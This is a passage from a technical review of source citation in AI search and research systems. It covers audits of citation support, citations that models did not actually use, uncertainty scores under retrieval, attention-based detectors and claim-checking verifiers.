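Two other choices make the support test strict. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not be intended to cover. The judge also checks one source at a time, so a claim that combines information from two pages can fail against both. Still, the result for Claude Opus 4.5 is plausible. On HalluHard's research questions, where the judge could search long documents for evidence, cited sources supported 70% of that model's claims.

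### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results and link to sources. Two audits found very different rates of support for their claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. In 4.1% of all cases, the claim conflicted with a source or the sources conflicted with each other, and in 7.0% the pages didn't mention the claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to health questions and found support for only 47.1% of 12,175 cited statements.

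| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | trending queries, two-thirds on sport or entertainment | health questions, typically about 31 words long |
| Dates | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Unit | atomic claim | paragraph or bullet point |
| Evidence | all readable pages cited anywhere in the overview | only the pages cited for that paragraph or bullet point |
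| Claims without a citation | included | left out |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast, a general language model | HallOumi, a small model trained to check claims |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1% |

The subject alone doesn't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found health to be the best-supported of their 19 topics, at 94.8%, although they had only 74 health overviews. Long questions also explain little of it, since support rose to just 49.9% when Agnoli and colleagues kept only single questions of up to 44 words.

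HallOumi's strictness accounts for about ten points. On 100 statements that people also judged, it accepted 76.1% of those the people accepted and rejected 90.9% of those they rejected. These rates allow an estimate of the true share:

corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

Because the sample of 100 is small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues' checker matched human verdicts on 98 of 100 claims, and it rated the other two more favorably than the humans did.

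The choice of evidence probably matters more. An overview in Xu and colleagues' audit typically cited eight pages, and a claim passed if any of them supported it. Agnoli and colleagues accepted support only from the pages cited for the statement being checked. An overview that cites the right pages but attaches them to the wrong statements does well in the first audit and badly in the second.

HallOumi also required support for a whole sentence to appear within a single stretch of about 1,200 words, so a sentence that combined two sources could fail. Xu and colleagues split such sentences into separate claims and accepted support that a reader would have to infer.

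Other choices made the gap smaller. Agnoli and colleagues counted a paragraph as supported if half its factual sentences passed, and they set aside statements whose only possible support was on a page they couldn't open. Xu and colleagues, however, did not read social media or video pages, so claims taken from those pages could count as unsupported. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cite them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could save the cited pages, which made some correct claims look wrong.

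Agnoli and colleagues mention a third evaluation, in which Oumi, the maker of HallOumi, used the same checker on overviews outside medicine and found 67% of statements supported. This suggests that about half of the gap between 89% and 47% comes from how the studies checked the claims, and the rest from harder questions or changes in Google's system. This split is rough because nobody has applied both methods to the same overviews.

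The stricter method better reflects what matters to someone who clicks the link beside a sentence. Its 47.1% rate still overstates recall, because it leaves out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting those as unsupported would lower the rate to 33%, or 40% after correcting for HallOumi's errors.

Xu and colleagues quote Google as saying that AI Overviews surface information "backed up by top web results". But 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, and both audits found claims that the cited pages did not support. Google also says that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", which is too vague to test.

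Xu and colleagues describe a source's credibility as largely independent of whether it supports the claims, so a citation to a reputable source is weak evidence that a claim is supported. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, one overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that none of the cited pages gave.

### Where research agents lose the source

In a deep research system, several agents may rewrite a fact before it reaches the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through three open-source systems in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). In each system, searchers summarise or extract text from web pages, researchers turn that material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

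Hirsch and colleagues looked for where an error began by comparing a sentence in the report with the text the orchestrator had received. The sentence failed if it made a claim with no basis in that text, took a claim from text that had no citation, dropped a claim's citation, or kept only some of the citations a claim needed. If the sentence passed, they repeated the test on the agent that had supplied the information. The automatic verdict matched the human label on 76% of 50 sentences.

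In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were claims with no basis in its input, and the rest were citation mistakes. AI-Q often had the evidence but no longer had a correct record of which page it came from, so a low recall doesn't mean that the agent made up every claim that failed. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and its errors were mostly fabrications. It often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source.

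The tracing method probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator, because it starts at the final report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Searchers that extracted text from a single page made mistakes in only 3.8% of their extracts.

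Following these results, AI-Q's orchestrator was given the extracts instead of the researchers' notes. On a set of 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The standard errors were three to four points, so the gains in recall could be partly due to chance.

### Sources that the model did not use

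Even when a source supports a claim, the model may not have used it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can write "Berlin" based on its training and then cite whichever passage agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. They call a citation *correct* if the source supports the claim, and *faithful* if the source also influenced the model to write it. The answer looks the same whether or not the citation is faithful, so testing faithfulness requires changing the input.

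Wallat and colleagues tested how Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite documents, chooses which documents to cite. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer into another document and ran the question again. When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for relevant documents it had not cited before and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. Such a short phrase is usually poor evidence, so they concluded that the model often chooses sources by matching words.

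Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, and added a comparison without the planted phrase. This comparison matters most for documents the model had already cited, because it would normally cite them again without the phrase. Counting every such citation as an effect of the phrase would greatly exaggerate the problem and may have inflated the 55% figure.

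When the phrase was planted in a relevant document that the model had not cited before, the model switched its citation to that document in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia topics, and in 3% on a set that used web pages. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. These rates are probably so far below 57% because the models and scoring rules were different. The added comparison can't explain the gap, since the model never cited these documents for the claim when the phrase was absent.

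Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model, including Search-R1 and ReSearch. Rewarding them for correct answers had not made their citations measurably more faithful. The test could only detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

Planting a phrase shows that a citation can move, but not whether the answer came from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages. A model that gave the changed fact had used the passages, and one that gave the original had relied on memory. Memory supplied 1.2% of the claims for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the largest one tested (14 billion parameters), and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

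These rates depend on the size of the change. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5% when the new date was 2 to 5 years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. An absurd date may stop a model from using a passage it would otherwise have used, so 8.5% is probably closer to the rate in normal use. About a quarter of the same model's answers gave the altered date but also included the date learned in training and an objection that the source seemed wrong.

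Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment checkers could not tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so checking whether the passage supports the claim can't reveal where the claim came from. That is right for unedited documents. In their experiment, though, the edited passages no longer contained the remembered date, so a good checker should have noticed the mismatch. Their result therefore also reflects the weakness of the checkers.

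van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to the other and measured how much this changed its tendency to add a citation. An important signal came from the place where the question repeats a name found in the document, such as "Uganda". The activity at the answer itself mattered less than they had expected. This suggests that the model can decide whether to cite separately from how it finds the answer.

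The experiment was likely to highlight names because the unrelated document was about a different subject. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have better tested whether the model cites a page merely because it contains the right name.

Whether a model used the source it cites matters little to a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there. It matters more when documents change. Suppose a company's assistant answers from memory that the refund period is 30 days and cites a policy page that also gives 30 days. A check of its citations would find nothing wrong. If the company then changes the page to 14 days, the assistant will still answer 30 and may cite the same page.

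### What an unopened citation tells a reader

A citation from a current search product or research agent usually leads to a real page on the right topic, but the page is much less certain to support the claim. In research reports, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77% across the commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested. Xu and colleagues' audit found that at least one of an overview's sources supported a given claim 89% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply to individual links.

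A citation also doesn't show that a claim is more trustworthy than the claims around it. In Abbas and colleagues' test, 15.4% of Llama's cited claims came from memory, almost the same as the 15.7% for all its claims. Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and those without citations did about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with them. Among the overviews with citations, the better-supported ones did not score higher either. A reader who doesn't open the source therefore learns where to look for evidence, but very little about whether the claim is supported or true.

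## Confidence and internal activity as signs of support

Besides citations, a system can record how probable each word was, whether the model gives the same answer on a second attempt, and how strongly the retrieved text affected the wording. Most products never show these measures. If any of them showed whether a claim is supported, a product could mark doubtful claims for the reader. But researchers designed many of them to predict whether an answer is correct, and several behave differently when the input includes documents.

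### Agreement between repeated answers

The simplest measure is the entropy of the next-token prediction. It can be high because the model hasn't learned the fact or because the sentence could continue in many equally good ways. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that token entropy doesn't distinguish between these causes.

*Predictive entropy* applies to whole answers. The system samples several answers to the same input and averages how improbable they were. With B sampled answers r_b and an input x,

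PE = −(1/B) Σ ln P(r_b|x)

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers look uncertain just because they are long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 4-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and a 20-token answer has 0.12. A common correction takes the N-th root of an N-token answer's probability, which gives 0.9 for both.

Predictive entropy treats two wordings of the same answer as a disagreement. *Semantic entropy* first groups the sampled answers by meaning, using an entailment model to put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Suppose a model is asked ten times when the Tessel Bridge opened, and it answers "1932" four times, "It opened in 1932" three times, "In 1932" once and "1935" twice. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is −Σ p ln p. Counting each wording separately gives 1.28. Grouping by meaning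 leaves eight answers for 1932 and two for 1935, which gives 0.50. The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 1.61 if they split evenly among five years. Other versions weight each answer by its probability instead of counting.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compared semantic entropy with predictive entropy on Gemma-7B, a small open model. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 and predictive entropy 0.68. On four other sets, the difference was about 0.03 or less.

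Low semantic entropy means only that the answers agree. If the training texts gave the wrong year often enough, all ten answers will repeat it and the score will be 0. A correct answer from memory also scores 0, even though no document supports it.

### How documents change the scores

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) gives five conditions for how an uncertainty score should change when a system adds documents to a question. It assumes that the documents are correct and don't contradict each other. The conditions are applied below to the bridge example, assuming the bridge opened in 1932.

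| Answer without documents | Answer with documents | What the documents support | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | 1932 | fall |
| 1935 | 1935 | 1932 | rise |
| 1935 | 1932 | 1932 | fall |
| 1932 | 1935 | 1932 | rise |
| 1932 | 1932 | nothing relevant | stay about the same |

They tested seven scores on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B, with 3,000 questions from each of three sets and ten sampled answers per question. The scores included predictive entropy, semantic entropy and three measures that use only the text of the sampled answers. None met all five conditions. The scores fell when the documents supported the final answer, as they should. But they usually also fell when the model kept a wrong answer or switched to one. On PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, Llama 2 sometimes abandoned a correct answer after reading the right document. Its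 average semantic entropy on those questions fell from 4.83 to 3.69, so it had become more certain of a worse answer. (These values use a different formula from the bridge example and aren't on the same scale.)

The evidence is weaker for wrong answers that the model kept. In the main test, Soudani and colleagues compared answers with a reference answer, not with the documents, so a wrong answer counted as contradicted even if the search had found nothing on the point. When they supplied the right document, uncertainty still fell on average for these answers, but the falls were not statistically significant. A second version of the test used an entailment model to check answers against the documents and gave similar results, but it counted a document that didn't address the answer as supporting it.

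Average uncertainty also fell regardless of what the documents contained. The table shows the averages on PopQA. The degree score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of sampled answers, so it is 0 when all the answers are identical.

| Model and score | No documents | Irrelevant document | BM25 search | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
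| Llama 2, degree score | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, degree score | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Mistral's certainty, as measured by the degree score, was almost as high with an irrelevant document as with the right one. A cutoff chosen using answers generated without documents would accept nearly every answer once retrieval was turned on.

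When an irrelevant document left Llama 2's answer unchanged, its predictive entropy on PopQA rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.91. The drop in average entropy with irrelevant documents must therefore come from questions where the document changed the answer. Perhaps the model replied to those questions each time that the document didn't contain the answer, since ten identical refusals would give entropy as low as ten identical factual answers.

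Soudani and colleagues corrected the scores by adding a check of the documents:

corrected score = (k₄ − k₁E − k₂R₁ − k₃R₂) × score

E measures how well the answers with and without documents agree. R₁ measures how well the documents support the answer given without them, and R₂ does the same for the final answer. All three range from 0 to 1. With the chosen weights (k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20), if the answer stays the same when documents are added, the correction multiplies its uncertainty by 0.20 if the documents fully support it and by 1.15 if they don't support it at all.

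Semantic entropy's AUROC on Natural Questions for Llama 2 rose from 0.675 to 0.759 when R₁ and R₂ came from MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents. It rose only to 0.698 with a general entailment model. Most of the weight is on R₂, so the checker probably accounts for most of the gain. When the model kept a wrong answer, its uncertainty still rose in only about a third of cases after the correction. Joren and colleagues' method, which combines a sufficiency label with the model's confidence, also relies on outside information about the documents.

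Some systems generate one answer from each retrieved passage and keep the answer with the lowest entropy. *LODESTAR* (2026) warns that this method can select an answer based on a misleading passage. For example, a passage that plainly states a false year may produce a lower-entropy answer than one that only implies the right year.

### Confidence that the model states

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. Researchers judge such statements partly by *calibration*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in it. If a model states 90% confidence for every answer and half are right, its ECE is 0.4. Stating 50% every time would bring the ECE to 0 but wouldn't help a reader tell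 right answers from wrong ones, so researchers also need AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the two.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model read three passages from Wikipedia, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The average ECE was above 0.4 for every combination of model and search method. The average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, so the stated confidence was only somewhat better than guessing at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

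Liu and colleagues then gave two of the models a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two extra passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the extra passages contradicted the right one, calibration became much worse, but the models' average confidence hardly changed. Irrelevant and loosely related passages raised average confidence. *CLADE* had found that pages with no clue to the answer made models more cautious, but in that test the right passage was missing. With the right passage always present, the models in Liu and colleagues' test apparently treated the extra text as further support.

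The NOVA method trains a model on about 2,000 of its own best responses, chosen by rules for handling bad passages. It reduced average ECE across the four models from 0.41 to 0.30 and raised Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75. Putting the rules in the prompt, without training, achieved about half the reduction in ECE but lowered AUROC for three of the four models. Those three models stated more realistic confidence levels overall, but these levels were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

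One of the rules is to ignore conflicting passages and answer from memory. Under this rule, confidence can be high for an answer that most of the passages contradict, so even a well-calibrated score may not indicate whether the passages support the answer. Liu and colleagues did not test larger or commercial models.

### Probabilities after contrastive decoding

Training can distort a model's probabilities before any decoding method does. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left token probabilities better calibrated than reinforcement learning did. In a system that searched only when the model's confidence was low, the better-calibrated model was better at identifying which questions needed a search.

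Contrastive decoding distorts confidence further because it replaces the model's probabilities with the result of a formula. In the Corran Theatre example, context-aware decoding raised the probability of 1934 from 45% to 86%. If the model is well calibrated and the passage's year is right in 45 of 100 such cases, a product that displayed 86% would overstate the answer's reliability by 41 percentage points.

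Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that subtracting a small model's predictions from a large one's extends the line between the two models' logits to estimate those of a much larger, hypothetical model. If a word's logit is 1 in the small model and 3 in the large one, continuing the line by the same distance gives 5. The extrapolation can also rule out an obvious answer, because the small model already gives it a high probability. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) subtracts a less certain prediction specifically to sharpen the model's own and raise its confidence.

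*Decoding Uncertainty* measured the effect on uncertainty scores for three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used a ranking score, scaled here so that 100 means that removing the most uncertain answers first works as well as removing the worst answers first. The results below are for TriviaQA.

| Model | Average token entropy, greedy → DoLa | Ranking score of that entropy, greedy → DoLa |
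|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.13 → 0.05 | 49.1 → 49.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 → 0.41 | 20.3 → 18.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.44 → 0.26 | 53.8 → 52.0 |

DoLa cut entropy by 41% to 62% without making entropy a better guide to quality. A system that searches when entropy exceeds a fixed cutoff would therefore search less often after switching to DoLa, even though the lower entropy would not be evidence of better answers.

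Other methods had larger effects. With a small amateur model, contrastive decoding reduced the ranking score of Llama 2's answer probabilities on TriviaQA from 63.0 to 16.0, but it improved the ranking of translations. SLED's score was −12.7, so its more confident answers tended to be worse. Its average negative log probability was −1,721. Real probabilities can't give a value below zero on this measure, so SLED's outputs in this test were evidently raw scores. The study didn't include retrieval or context-aware decoding, and it measured ranking, not calibration, so the 41-point error in the theatre example remains only an illustration.

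A system can avoid the problem by saving the ordinary probabilities, which contrastive decoding computes anyway, but these would still not reveal every error. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings of a layer contrast on 200 wrong answers and 200 right ones, all of which models had given with high confidence. No setting produced a meaningful net gain. One setting on Mistral-7B corrected 11% of the wrong answers but made 8% of the right ones wrong.

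### How much the context changes a sentence

A detector can make the same comparison as context-aware decoding, with and without the passage, on a finished answer. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scores each sentence by the average change in its tokens' log probabilities:

gap = average of [ln p(token with context) − ln p(token without context)]

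If the passage raises the probability of "1932" from 0.05 to 0.60, that token contributes ln 12, or about 2.5. If "railway" rises only from 0.18 to 0.20, it contributes about 0.1. The detector flags sentences whose tokens have a low average contribution. The probabilities can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer, so the method also works on answers from commercial systems.

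Bouke tested it on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Across six scoring models, its AUROC for finding unsupported sentences was 0.72 to 0.75. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is with the context present, reached only 0.60 to 0.67. Giving every sentence the average gap of its whole answer, instead of its own gap, lowered the best result from 0.75 to 0.69. A scoring model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 14 billion. It used about 1/47 as much computation as a language-model judge, but the judge was clearly more accurate, at 0.85.

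The AUROC was 0.70 on meeting summaries and 0.60 on RAGBench, which consists of short factual answers. According to Bouke, the RAGBench score is lower because the scoring model can often predict such answers without the passage. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 without the passage and 0.98 with it, the gap is only 0.03, and a supported sentence looks unsupported. Long contexts may also have lowered the score, because the test cut off text in about a quarter of the RAGBench cases.

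The same method can point to evidence by removing one part of the context at a time and finding the part whose removal lowers a sentence's probability most. For 120 sentences that had support, three annotators found that this part fully or partly supported 82.5% of them. It is therefore a useful place for a reader to start checking a sentence. However, the method also returns a part of the context for unsupported sentences, which the test didn't include.

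### Attention and copying

Attention is another way to see where an answer came from, and the model computes it anyway. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that a model is more likely to make things up when it attends to its own earlier words than when it attends to the documents. Each layer has many attention heads, which calculate their weights separately. For each head, the detector computes

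lookback ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(answer)]

where A is the average attention per token. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to 300 tokens of context and 40% to 20 tokens of answer. The averages are 0.002 and 0.02, so the ratio is only 0.09, although most of the attention went to the context.

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads. A simple classifier learned a weight for each head from answers and summaries in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. The table compares the AUROC of detectors trained on question answering with that of detectors that read the model's internal vectors at layer 28.

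| Detector and what it judges | New examples of the same task | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, marked stretches | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Internal vectors, marked stretches | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Lookback ratios, eight-token windows | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Internal vectors, eight-token windows | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The first two rows describe an easier task than detection in a live system, because someone has already separated the supported spans from the unsupported ones. With fixed windows of eight tokens, which can contain both, the detectors did well on the task they were trained on and much worse on a new one. The classifier that used internal vectors did best on the training task and worst on summaries, probably because it had learned details specific to question answering.

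A lookback detector can also guide what the model writes. The model writes eight continuations, each eight tokens long, and the system keeps the one the detector rates highest. On XSum, a set of news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. An entailment model used in the same way reached 59.0%.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to separate the influence of the documents from that of parametric knowledge inside Llama 2 7B. Some attention heads, called copying heads, carry words from the input toward the output. Feed-forward layers, which process each position on its own, hold much of the model's parametric knowledge. For each head, Sun and colleagues took the 10% of context tokens with the most attention and measured how closely their average vector resembled the vector at the current token. For each feed-forward layer, they used the Jensen–Shannon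 divergence to compare the predictions just before and after it. A large divergence means that parametric knowledge changed the prediction a lot.

The context score was higher in supported answers for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. The late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in unsupported answers. Further analysis suggested that the heads had usually attended to the right text, but that the model lost the information before it produced the word. This would explain why attention alone is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is supported.

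These are average differences between groups, so many individual answers may not fit the pattern. Sun and colleagues therefore also disturbed the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward layers. Either change made supported answers less probable, and the same changes to other parts of the model had a smaller effect. This shows that the model needs these parts to reproduce its sources, but it is weaker evidence that they cause the unsupported claims models make in normal use.

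Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, traced each piece of an answer back through the model's calculations to the text that contributed most to it. Unsupported pieces depended more on what the model had just written and less on the documents. Their detector uses this internal signal mostly to select each piece's main sources, which it then passes with the piece to a small language model trained to compare texts.

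### Influence without support

Wallat and colleagues' distinction between influence and support also applies to internal signals, which measure influence. The example below uses the passage that gives the Tessel Bridge's opening year as 1932 and its main span as 310 metres, with invented probabilities for the key word in each claim.

| Claim | Without the passage | With the passage | Gap | In the passage? |
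|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1932 (new to the model) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.8 | yes |
| It opened in 1932 (already known) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | yes |
| It carries a railway | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.1 | no |
| Its total length is 310 metres | 0.001 | 0.30 | 5.7 | no |

The claim about total length has the largest gap, but the passage does not support it. The model took the number from the passage and attached it to the wrong measurement. This could happen even if a copying head attended to exactly the right token. To find the error, a checker has to compare the meaning of the claim with that of the passage, because no measure of how strongly the passage affected the claim shows whether the two agree.

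A similar result comes from models that describe images. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that objects in the picture and objects the model made up received almost the same amount of attention. Images differ from text, but the finding shows that a model can attend to its evidence and still describe something that isn't there.

A false passage can also strongly influence an answer. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), one model answered 92.8% of a set of questions correctly from memory but 36.0% after reading misleading passages, even though the prompt warned that the context might be wrong. An answer copied from such a passage would have a large gap and a high lookback ratio.

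Measuring the context's influence still helps find many unsupported claims. Bouke's best detector, which combined several context measures with perplexity and length, ranked sentences that contradicted the source about as well as sentences that added to it (0.78 and 0.77). The context therefore tends to influence misstatements less than accurate statements, perhaps because the passage raises the probability of the accurate wording more. The total length of the bridge is an exception, but a reader can't tell that from the score alone.

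### Moving a detector to another model

Most detectors that use internal activity are trained on one model's errors, but companies replace their models every few months. Chuang and colleagues trained a lookback detector on Llama 2 7B and tested it on the 13B version, using a fitted formula to convert the larger model's 1,600 ratios into the 1,024 that the detector takes as input. On question answering, its AUROC for marked stretches was 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a detector trained on the 13B model. Both models belong to the same family, so the loss could be greater between models from different families. *LEMON* (2026) addresses this problem with a monitor meant to work on the attention of models that weren't used to train it.

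Another solution is to have the same small model read every answer. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) gives an open model the source, the question and the finished answer, then looks for signs of an unsupported claim in that model's activity. This works whichever system wrote the answer. The reading model's family mattered more than its size. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did better on RAGTruth than one with 8 billion. The layers with the clearest signal also depended on the task, so a detector that reads one fixed layer may do badly on a new kind of question.

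*RAGognizer* (2026) instead trains the detector and the answering model together. This made supported and unsupported tokens easier to tell apart inside the model and reduced the model's unsupported claims. The signal partly carried over to questions that the documents didn't fully cover. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the training data, so the detector learned to reproduce Gemini's labels, including the wrong ones.

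The same signal can indicate support in one model's answers and a lack of support in another's. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how closely the sentences of 5,767 answers resembled the retrieved passages. Supported answers resembled the passages more than unsupported ones for three Llama 2 models, as expected, but the reverse was true for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-4's answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard got the highest possible score because it followed the wording of the passages closely, although it added something they didn't contain. This measure uses only the text, but a detector based on internal activity could have the same problem.

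The reversal is uncertain. The differences were small for every model, and the AUROC for Llama 2 was only 0.49 to 0.54. GPT-3.5's was much lower, at 0.24, but its error rate implies only about 11 unsupported answers in the test set, and GPT-4's implies about six. The keyboard example still illustrates a plausible risk. A weak model often strays from its sources, which makes its errors easy to spot, while a stronger model may put an unsupported detail into sentences that otherwise follow the source closely. A detector trained on the weak model's errors could miss the stronger model's errors.

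## Checking each claim against its source

A separate verifier compares a claim's meaning with the source, regardless of how the model produced the claim. It can therefore find errors that measures of influence miss, such as the false claim about the Tessel Bridge's total length. It needs only the source and the finished answer, so it also works on answers from commercial models.

### From answer to verdict

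Suppose a search returns a passage that gives the Tessel Bridge's opening year as 1932 and its main span as 310 metres. The model writes, "Ilse Marten designed the Tessel Bridge, which opened in 1932. Its main span measures 310 metres, and it carries a railway."

The verifier first splits this answer into four atomic claims, about the designer, the year, the span and the railway. It must keep words such as "not", "about" and "probably", because dropping them changes what the source must show. It then replaces words such as "it" with what they refer to, so that each claim can be checked on its own. For example, "It carries a railway" becomes "The Tessel Bridge carries a railway."

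The verifier then selects the parts of the source to compare with each claim. Some verifiers pick the text that shares the most distinctive words with the claim, and others work through the whole source in overlapping windows. A model judges whether the selected text entails the claim, usually by giving a score from 0 to 1. The claim passes if its score is above a threshold such as 0.5. In this example, the claims about the year and the span pass, while those about the designer and the railway fail. The system keeps the claims that passed and deletes or repairs the others.

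Checking each claim takes many comparisons, even for a short text. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), FActScore's biographies are 110 to 150 words long and contain 26 to 41 claims each, so comparing every claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

### Small checkers and large judges

*MiniCheck* introduced a checker with 770 million parameters to reduce the cost of running these comparisons. The checker is meant to detect when a source supports only part of a sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a summary reports that airlines regard weather and labor problems as beyond their control, and that experts disagree. The expert in the source disagrees only about labor problems and accepts that airlines can't control the weather.

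The checker was trained partly on synthetic documents. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when taken together. It then wrote a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. A second method removed sentences from real documents. The training set combined 14,000 examples from these two methods with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The checker matched GPT-4 on a collection of ten benchmarks at 1/400 of the cost. It checked whole sentences without splitting them into atomic claims, but a system that repairs sentences still has to find out which part failed.

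Newer large models do better than small checkers on difficult claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 checkers on 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks. Each checker's score is the average of its F1 for unsupported claims and its F1 for supported claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which for unsupported claims are the share of flags that are correct and the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0, OpenAI's o1 85.4, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck 81.2 and Llama 3.1 8B 67.2. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 general models and put o1 first. MiniCheck fell furthest behind on claims that require several steps of reasoning, and extra training on such claims helped a small checker considerably.

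The researchers calculated these scores after correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous claims. Before these changes, MiniCheck ranked above o1. To find doubtful labels, the researchers looked for disagreements between the labels and the outputs of four language models. The corrections may therefore favor language models somewhat, although the ranking excludes those four.

For some purposes, an even smaller model is enough. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that an entailment model with 184 million parameters scored claims in biographies at least as well as much larger language models. They report that it used less than a hundredth of the computation. But by their estimates, one pass by gpt-oss-20b takes only 29 times as much computation as the entailment model, so the reported saving may include the five passes they averaged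 in other tests.

### Checking in layers

A judge can miss details when it reads a long source all at once, or evidence spread across passages when it reads the source in pieces. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in *RT4CHART*. Their system first compares each claim with every window of 25 sentences, with neighbouring windows overlapping by 10, and labels the claim as entailed, contradicted or not in the context for each window. If any window contradicts the claim, the first verdict is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting window is enough for "entailed".

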